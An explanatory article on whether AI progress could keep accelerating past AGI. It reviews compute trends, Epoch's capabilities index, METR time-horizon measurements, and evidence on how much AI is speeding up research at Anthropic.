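# Whether AI progress could keep accelerating past AGI and bring a series of transformative changes

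## What does the claim say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical human. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that outperforms large groups of human experts on nearly all tasks. Neither has an agreed test, and people disagree about how close AGI is. Many people still picture the arrival of such AI as a single event that separates one kind of world from another. In the 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity*, for example, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge treated the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as an "event" and expected to be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

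In June 2026, fourteen researchers at Google DeepMind wrote in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) that AI progress might keep accelerating in the coming years, or at least that this "cannot be ruled out". If it does, they wrote, it could be inaccurate to picture the arrival of AGI as a single step change. A better picture might be "a series of transformative societal changes", which would follow from breakthroughs that AI makes possible across many areas of science and technology.

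The claim is heavily hedged. Its three sentences contain "cannot be ruled out", two uses of "might" and two of "could", and they give no probability. The authors think AI may equally run into natural limits by the end of the decade under current methods, and that even a superintelligence would not be certain to cure ageing or restore the climate. They conclude that if nobody can rule out rapid, far-reaching progress, people should be measuring and modelling it.

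A claim in this form is easy to defend, because one need only show that no known obstacle is certain to stop progress. It is less useful to people making plans, who need to know how likely continued acceleration is and how fast it would be. The lead author has continued working on the argument in *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), a November essay that describes the period beyond AGI as a subject moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research and questions of governance.

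### AGI and superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Current models already beat people at many things, so the first AGI will be superhuman in many ways. AGI arrives when an AI's weaker abilities reach the level of an ordinary person. By then its stronger abilities may have been in use for years, which makes the arrival somewhat less dramatic.

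The bar for ASI is far higher. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify, because each is superhuman in only one domain. By this definition, an ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. The experts' work would amount to hundreds of thousands of expert-years, about what an entire specialised research field or a large corporation puts in over a decade.

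The definition limits the group to 2010 tools because a group with better tools could in theory win any contest by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. The definition also allows one ASI to consist of millions of copies working together, so no single copy has to be a genius. An AI that matches human experts across the board without surpassing them falls somewhere in the wide gap between AGI and ASI.

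Both definitions are based on a continuous scale of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the fourteen authors, proposed in 2007 to measure intelligence as an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Nobody can compute this score exactly, and the authors use it only to give their informal definitions some grounding. AGI is one point on this scale, and nothing marks it as the point where everything should change. However, the scale cannot prove that real progress is smooth, and the authors accept that actual systems may be far above humans at some tasks and below them at others.

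The question changes if AGI is defined differently. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has collected several definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is more than a median person can do. Other definitions require $100 billion in profits, or 10 percent annual growth in world output. The growth definition makes AGI and economic upheaval simultaneous, so anyone who adopts it can no longer ask whether one would come long before the other.

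### Three meanings of progress

Genewein and colleagues use "progress" in three senses, mostly to mean improvement in AI capability. This includes greater effectiveness, where a system does on its own what no system could do before, and greater efficiency, where a system achieves the same result with less computing power or money.

They also mean progress in science and technology, including turning a theoretical breakthrough into a widely available product. They suggest "economic compression" as a partial measure, such as a century's worth of economic growth within a single decade. At 2 percent a year, a century of growth multiplies output about sevenfold. To do that in ten years, an economy would have to grow by about 22 percent a year.

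Progress in society is the loosest of the three senses. The authors use it to mean developments that preserve or enhance people's autonomy, dignity and flourishing, and that societies broadly recognise as beneficial. They consider measuring it far outside their scope.

The claim begins with AI capability, which researchers can measure at least roughly, and ends with changes in society, for which it includes no measure. Faster progress in AI does not automatically bring faster progress in medicine, and a new drug changes little until patients take it. A transformative change also does not have to be an improvement.

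### Patterns of growth

Suppose a quantity starts at 1. With linear growth, it increases by the same amount every year, for example to 2, 3, 4 and then 5. With exponential growth, it increases by the same factor every year, for example to 2, 4, 8 and then 16, so every doubling takes the same amount of time.

Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on. These times add up to no more than two years, so the formula passes every finite number by the end of the second year. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, which is the source of the popular term "the Singularity". Nothing physical reaches infinity, and Genewein and colleagues note that frictions in finite systems typically slow growth long before that point. The curve then becomes S-shaped, with a slow start,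 a steep middle and a levelling off.

A quantity grows hyperbolically when its percentage growth rate rises as it gets larger, rather than staying constant as in exponential growth. AI capability might grow this way if better AI speeds up AI research and that research yields still better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a feedback loop can die out, settle into exponential growth or keep accelerating, depending on its strength.

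Which pattern is under way often cannot be determined from early data, since the lower half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential curve. The word "accelerate" is also ambiguous. An exponential process adds more every year, so it accelerates in absolute terms, but its percentage growth rate stays constant. Two people looking at the same chart can therefore disagree about whether progress is accelerating and both be right, because they are using different measures.

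### Effective compute

AI developers have made much of their progress by using more computing power, or "compute". Genewein and colleagues start from its growth rate. For six decades, improvements in chips have let a dollar buy about 1.5 times as much computation each year. Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. Multiplying these rates gives yearly growth of 3.75-fold, close to the roughly fourfold growth in the compute that developers use for the largest training runs.

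Algorithmic efficiency has also improved, meaning that it takes less compute to reach a given level of performance. The authors' example is AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. The compute needed to match its performance has since fallen about threefold a year, which is as good for a developer as tripling its number of chips every year. The three factors therefore multiply into one quantity, effective compute, which grows 11.25-fold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3). The authors conservatively round this down to 10.

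| Factor | Growth per year | Time to double | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 1.5× | about 20 months | 5× |
| More investment | 2.5× | about 9 months | 39× |
| Better algorithms | 3× | about 8 months | 81× |
| All three | 11.25× | about 3.4 months | 16,000× |
| All three, rounded down | 10× | about 3.6 months | 10,000× |

The hardware figure is probably the most solid, and the figure for algorithms looks the least certain. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate, based on many benchmarks, of about sixfold a year for modern AI models. Cunningham and colleagues use a simpler measure, the training time developers need to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

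The choice of figure matters a great deal after a few years because growth compounds. With the sixfold figure, effective compute would grow 22.5-fold a year and about 256,000-fold in four years, compared with about 8,000-fold in four years with the lower figure. The companies that build the leading models know their own algorithmic progress best but publish little about it. Cunningham and colleagues list its growth rate inside the labs first among the biggest unknowns.

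Effective compute is also only an input. If each equal step in ability requires ten times as much of it as the step before, then tenfold growth a year produces one step a year, which is linear progress. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, progress is exponential. Genewein and colleagues think it is impossible to say definitively which is the case. The tenfold figure also does not show that the growth rate is rising, because growth by a constant factor of ten is ordinary exponential growth. The rate rises only if the factor increases, and Genewein and colleagues say just that it may be increasing.

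### Where the idea comes from

The reasoning behind the claim dates back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues dispute that certainty because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the process may run short of something it needs, such as data or compute. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the mathematician Ray Solomonoff gave dates for a set of milestones that included a general theory of problem solving, self-improving AI and the comprehension of English, and he placed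 the arrival of AGI between about 2022 and 2076. Genewein and colleagues credit Solomonoff with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth through AI self-improvement, and they trace the inventor Ray Kurzweil's two books on the Singularity (2005 and 2024) to that essay. They also argue that AI progress could feed back on itself, but they don't treat an intelligence explosion as certain.

### What has to hold

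The whole sequence requires AI progress to speed up, on some measure that reflects what AI can do. The speed-up has to last despite the growing difficulty of research and possible shortages of chips, energy, data and money. It has to continue past human level, through larger scale, new methods, groups of cooperating AIs or AI that improves AI. It has to spread to other sciences and to the economy, where laboratory experiments and factories cannot run as fast as software. Finally, the results have to change society at different times.

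These conditions build on one another, so the full sequence is less likely than any single part. If, for illustration, each condition had an 80 percent chance of holding once the previous ones held, all five would hold about a third of the time. Someone can therefore find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

Society might go through several large changes even if AI progress at the frontier stopped accelerating. If the best models stopped improving, cheaper hardware and more efficient software could still spread their existing abilities widely, a prospect that Genewein and colleagues call "cognitive industrialization".

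Progress could also be too fast to produce a series of changes. If new medicines, materials and machines all came into use within the same few months, people would experience one upheaval, much as Vinge imagined, even though AI progress had accelerated and spread as the claim requires. A series needs gaps between the changes, and those gaps depend on how unevenly AI speeds up different kinds of work. For example, an AI system may find a mathematical proof in days, while a clinical trial can still take years.

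## Is AI progress speeding up?

On the two measures researchers follow most closely, AI progress sped up around 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. It is less clear whether progress sped up again in 2026. That debate began in the spring with a single Anthropic model, and in November new models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored well above the earlier trend. By then, many of the tests that could have settled the question had become too easy for the best models.

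### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark is a poor guide to long-run progress because early models score close to zero on it and later ones score close to the maximum. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The method gives every model a capability score and every benchmark a difficulty score, choosing the values that best fit all the results. Models that have taken several benchmarks allow the method to compare those benchmarks. If models that do well on benchmark A usually fail benchmark B, then B must be harder, and a model that does well on B gets a high score even if nobody ran it on A. The units are arbitrary, according to Globaia, a site that charts the index. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130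 points and GPT-5 150, and a score is meaningful only when compared with another model's. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, which can move old scores by a few points.

Among non-reasoning models, the record score on the ECI rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Their trend line began more than four points above the older one, and the record has since risen by 14 points a year, more than twice as fast. A straight line fits the scores since then well, so progress on the ECI sped up once and then held steady for nearly two years.

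The steeper line more likely reflects a real change than an effect of the scale, because Epoch AI found that some other measures of ability also broke from their old trend when reasoning models arrived. The scale could still explain it, since a one-point gain near 155 may represent less real improvement than a one-point gain near 125.

Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. The old trend line stood at about 168 that week, and Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the next record-setting model ran from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2's score was therefore at the top of the range, which a new record would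 exceed only about one time in twenty if the old trend still held.

The six extra points equal about five months of progress at the old pace. Two companies reached the same level in the same month, so the gain is probably not a quirk of one model. More models are needed to tell whether the line has become steeper or has just jumped to a higher level.

### Time horizons

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR first pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at every task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 percent. METR also publishes time horizons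 for 80 percent success.

The newsletter Understanding AI describes one eight-hour task, which is to speed up trade-execution software by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips without changing what it does. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

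A model's time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time the model can work alone. AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people in the comparison are new to each project, so a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a working day.

GPT-2, released in 2019, could manage tasks about two seconds long. METR originally estimated that this length, called the time horizon, had since doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR revised its tasks and re-estimated the horizons, finding a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period (METR 2026). For models since 2023, changes to the tests and the set of models shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131.

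*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the revision, puts the doubling time for models since 2024 even lower, at about three and a half months. That is tenfold growth a year, compared with about threefold before. The essay predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards its successes. Developers could expand this training very quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, but once it uses a large share, it can't grow much faster than their total computing power.

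### Steady on one scale, accelerating on another

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of one hour, and the horizon doubles every seven months. The last column of the table shows what happens if the doubling time falls to three and a half months after month 14.

| Month | Horizon, constant doubling time | Hours gained since the row above | Horizon, doubling time halves after month 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
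| 0 | 1 hour | – | 1 hour |
| 7 | 2 hours | 1 | 2 hours |
| 14 | 4 hours | 2 | 4 hours |
| 21 | 8 hours | 4 | 16 hours |
| 28 | 16 hours | 8 | 64 hours |

Even with a constant doubling time, the number of hours grows faster and faster, as in any exponential growth. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling covers the same distance, this growth appears as a straight line. Only the growth in the last column curves upward on both scales.

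In this respect the ECI works much like a logarithmic scale. On recent trends, the ECI rises 14 points a year while the time horizon doubles nearly three times, so each doubling corresponds to about five points. A straight line on Epoch AI's chart and an exponential curve in METR's time horizon, measured in hours, can therefore describe the same progress.

METR fitted several curves to data on models released up to March 2025. An exponential curve fitted much better than either a straight line in hours or a hyperbolic curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. METR also saw no sign of a slowdown. The faster doubling since 2024 could be a single switch to a steeper exponential or the start of a hyperbolic curve, and a few years of data aren't enough to tell which.

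Even on a logarithmic scale, equal increases in time horizon may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Increasing the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the measured growth in the years when models passed through the three-to-30-minute range probably came from this unevenness in the scale.

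This doesn't explain the later growth, because the difficulty rises steadily again above 30 minutes. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, came out in February 2026. The increase in horizon between the two models implies a doubling every two and a half months.

METR's estimate of the growth rate appears more reliable than its estimate of any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and for people who had tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubles the human time for every task also doubles every horizon, so the growth rate stays the same. An error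 that grows with task length could change the growth rate, for instance if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks, the model represented about six months of progress in two months. The commentator Benjamin Todd set out four possible explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

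The apparent speed-up might have been a fluke, since Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may just have caught up. One model should also barely move an estimate of the trend, yet Anthropic's own estimate of the speed-up was either 1.9-fold or 4.3-fold, depending on which earlier model it treated as the turning point.

Anthropic might also have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times larger. Such a jump makes progress arrive sooner than it otherwise would, but a company can't repeat it every few months.

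The other two explanations would mean a lasting change. One is that a model that learns to plan and correct its own mistakes over several weeks might be able to do the same over several months. If so, time horizons would grow faster than exponentially. A commenter on Todd's essay objected that junior programmers who can finish a task of several weeks are still not ready to lead a project of several years. The other explanation is that AI might already have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd thought the productivity gains were too small to account for the jump. He considered a fluke or extra compute the most plausible explanations but didn't rule out the others.

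The choice of index mattered less than it first seemed. Outside analysts converted Anthropic's own data to Epoch AI's scale and put Mythos Preview at about 161, roughly on trend. But the trend line that Epoch AI fitted later was at 159.5 in early April, so a score of 161 would have put the model about six weeks ahead of trend.

Todd also expected a time horizon of around 40 hours, though the longest task used to measure it took 30 hours. METR added the model to its chart on 8 May with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

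The next models looked like a return to normal. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in late April, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, half a point above the line. By mid-August no newer model had beaten Fable 5, and the line had risen to two points above its score. A fluke or a one-off rise in compute therefore looked like the better explanation.

The November scores again raised the possibility that AI progress is speeding up. The record rose by 11.5 points in the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, compared with about six points under the old trend. That figure depends heavily on the starting point, because the record did not change for part of the summer. Since September 2024, when the trend line begins, the record has risen by an average of about 17 points a year, compared with the 14 that Epoch AI had estimated.

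The change is larger within Anthropic's own line of models. On Epoch AI's scores, the company's best model improved by about 13 points a year between October 2024 and September 2025, and by about 24 points a year from then until Fable 5.2. Catching up explains only part of this increase, because Anthropic was three points behind the leader in September 2025 and has gained 27 since. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR staff who examined Anthropic from the inside also found that the pace of progress on the company's internal index had roughly doubled over the past year. A lasting change at Anthropic is therefore more plausible than it was in the spring, although Mythos Preview alone could not have established it.

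### Running out of tests

The tasks behind METR's original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) noted in its February progress report. By then, Claude Opus 4.6 could already complete most of them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the model's time horizon as 12 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Because that range is so wide, the doubling time since GPT-5 could be anywhere from five weeks to five months.

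In January Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, but by early March thought that much too cautious. Cotra also explained that the range was so wide because there are few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person instead of timing anyone. When a model passes nearly every task, the results also don't show how much harder a task it could have done. An acceleration could therefore begin without appearing on the chart, and a few lucky successes on long tasks could look like an acceleration.

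On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and warned in the second half of the title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

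Longer tasks alone won't solve the measurement problem. A program can check in seconds whether code passes its tests, but an expert has to read a research plan to judge it, and two experts may disagree. Timing people on tasks that take months would also be slow and expensive.

Another weakness of tests that a program can grade is that scores can rise faster than general ability, even if developers don't cheat. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so training improves the same kinds of work that most benchmarks measure. Sometimes the test questions also end up in the training data. This is partly why SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of whether models can fix real software bugs, lost its value. OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, as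 Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

### Closer to paid work

One way around these problems is to test AI on work that people have already been paid to do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses real freelance projects and measures how often an AI agent's result is at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, compared with about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

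That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months, and easy grading is unlikely to explain it, because the standard is a professional's finished work. Progress was very fast, but it would take at least a third measurement to show that the pace is rising. Percentage scores also tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so steady improvement in ability can look like a sudden surge between 2 and 40 percent.

Revenue is even harder to game, since customers pay only for what they find useful. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic's share increased, the total grew faster, even if neither company's own growth rate rose. Any record or average that combines several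 companies can speed up in this way.

Benchmark results may also be a poor guide to everyday research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. The extrapolation implied that at the start of September 2026, AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent success. That task length was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

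Naam's argument is strongest against forecasters who extend METR's curve far beyond the tasks METR has tested. It is weaker evidence on whether progress is speeding up, because a horizon can be a hundred times shorter and still double at the same rate, and four months is a short time to measure growth. The comparison also uses little or no data from Anthropic, where the signs of acceleration are clearest. Still, METR has found much the same weakness in its own work. AI performs substantially worse when people grade the whole result than when automatic checks do. A freelance project comes with a brief and the necessary files, whereas research inside a company depends on unwritten context. The same model might therefore complete a large freelance project but be reliable only for ten-minute pieces of a researcher's work.

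## How much is AI speeding up AI research?

METR investigated inside Anthropic in autumn 2026 and concluded that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI is probably the main reason it can keep up that pace. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI now writes most of the code at both companies.

People who disagree about how much AI speeds up AI research are often comparing different quantities. AI may help a programmer finish one task ten times faster. The programmer's weekly output rises by less, because much of the week goes to planning experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. The company's overall progress rises by even less, because it also depends on computing power, which faster programming doesn't increase. An employee can therefore feel twelve times faster while the company's models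 improve only twice as fast.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

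Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a speed closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brings about two years of progress at the old pace. The real uncertainty is wider than the interval, which accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The result also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no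 acceleration, to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, which would exaggerate the later rise. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.4 could be too low. METR did not rule out either explanation. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow before late 2025, so part of the doubling may be a recovery from that period.

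Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. METR dated them by when most Anthropic employees could first use them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same slope before and after it, could explain the data from the public models alone. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) The internal models make that explanation much less plausible. Including the most recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

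Outsiders can check only a small part of this. Anthropic was allowed to redact anything that was not public, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that the full case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

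Two details of the process affect how far to trust METR's judgement. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### How much of the acceleration AI explains

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute that triples every year goes with steady progress, so compute could have caused a speed-up only if its growth rate had changed, and METR had the internal data to check for this. In the spring, Todd attributed Mythos Preview to an unusually large increase in training compute. METR's finding counts against extending that explanation to the whole year.

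The remaining possible causes are hiring, better methods that people found without AI's help, and AI itself. In the interviews, one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that testing an idea used to require a day or two of programming, so some experiments never happened, and that with AI people now tried far more of them. METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. By October 2026, it thought AI accounted for most of the increase, "perhaps" 80 percent.

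The 80 percent figure is METR's subjective guess, based on the interviews, the usage data and evidence that Anthropic has redacted. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the share. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, notes that the team's reasons for crediting AI are also redacted. The public evidence that AI is the main cause is therefore much weaker than the public evidence that progress has sped up.

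Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, that the two estimates, taken at face value, imply that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This matches 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. The same calculation gives about 1.2 if progress has become only 1.3 times as fast, and 2.4 if it has become three times as fast.

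Few forecasters expected a figure as high as 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of reaching it by November below 4 percent. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The forecasts may have been too cautious, or METR's estimate may be too high. Lifland and colleagues mostly drew the first conclusion and moved their forecasts earlier.

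Anthropic's own estimates also rose during the year. In April it said the effect of AI was "well short" of a doubling. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the August report, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It considered a higher figure plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

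These differences matter because Anthropic has tied a safety threshold to a doubling of its overall progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic later said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for a doubling, and Cotra thinks it already has.

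### How much faster the researchers work

The most striking estimates are self-reported by staff. In a March 2026 survey, the median Anthropic employee reported producing four times as much with AI as without it. In informal Slack polls in October, where people voted with emoji, the average was about twelve times.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in April, illustrates how large a true fourfold gain would be. The company would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and losing all of it in exchange for technical staff who could do four hours of work in every hour, without tiring, at everything from coding to meetings. The essay described a gain of that size as very unlikely at the time. Most people who report being four times faster are probably thinking of their coding, or of the tasks that went well.

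People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025, a METR trial randomly assigned whether experienced open-source programmers could use AI on each task. They believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower. Both the models and people's skill with them have improved a lot since, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but those improvements are less of a reason to dismiss the programmers' misjudgment of their own speed.

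METR started a larger trial in August 2025, but many developers would not take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to stay away, so the trial would understate its benefit. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also changed who joined, and some of the recorded working times were unreliable. METR (2026) concluded in February that the data could not provide a reliable estimate of AI's current effect. Trials like this provide the best evidence on the question, but they have become difficult to run because AI tools are so popular.

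AI companies' internal surveys also have weaknesses. Anthropic used one to support its case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) found in a May review that the survey offered little evidence either way, because it was poorly framed and had a small sample and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

### Why eight times as much code is not eight times as much research

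In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024, and Claude wrote over 80 percent of the merged code. However, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

In a July 2026 note on METR's website, Thomas Kwa worked out how large the true gain might be. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The simplest version supposes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. It uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function:

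research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

The exponent 0.5 is the elasticity, so a 1 percent increase in code raises research output by about 0.5 percent. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2.83, the square root of 8.

One might object that extra code adds almost nothing without extra thinking, because research needs both. Kwa tested this by varying how easily code can replace other work, while requiring every version to produce the eightfold rise that Anthropic observed.

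| Code can replace other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (0.5) | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| Moderately (1) | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| Well (2) | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| Very well (3) | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The last column barely changes with the assumption about how well code replaces other work. If code replaces other work poorly, researchers gain little from writing more of it and shift their time elsewhere. They could then produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which frees most of their day for thinking. If code replaces other work well, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest gain in speed is enough to explain the eightfold rise. The column's stability is partly luck, because the assumption has almost no effect when code output rises about 7.4-fold, which is close to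 eight.

Kwa then allowed for AI helping more with unimportant code than with important code, which lowers the result to between 2.3 and 2.7. A larger doubt is that a line of code may do less than it used to, because AI tends to write longer programs for the same job. Among ten developers in METR's early trial, code for tasks done with AI was probably 1.2 to 2.6 times as long. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as wordy, which is the middle of that range, useful code has risen only 4.4-fold and the researcher speed-up falls to about two.

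But wordiness can't easily explain the recent growth. AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level, and that figure rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. People may also be writing programs they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a visual map of a project's tasks, or coding more because it has become fun. Taking all this into account, Kwa's central estimate is that AI speeds researchers up by a factor of about 2.5 through coding alone. Help with other work would raise the estimate. If AI made the non-coding half even 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

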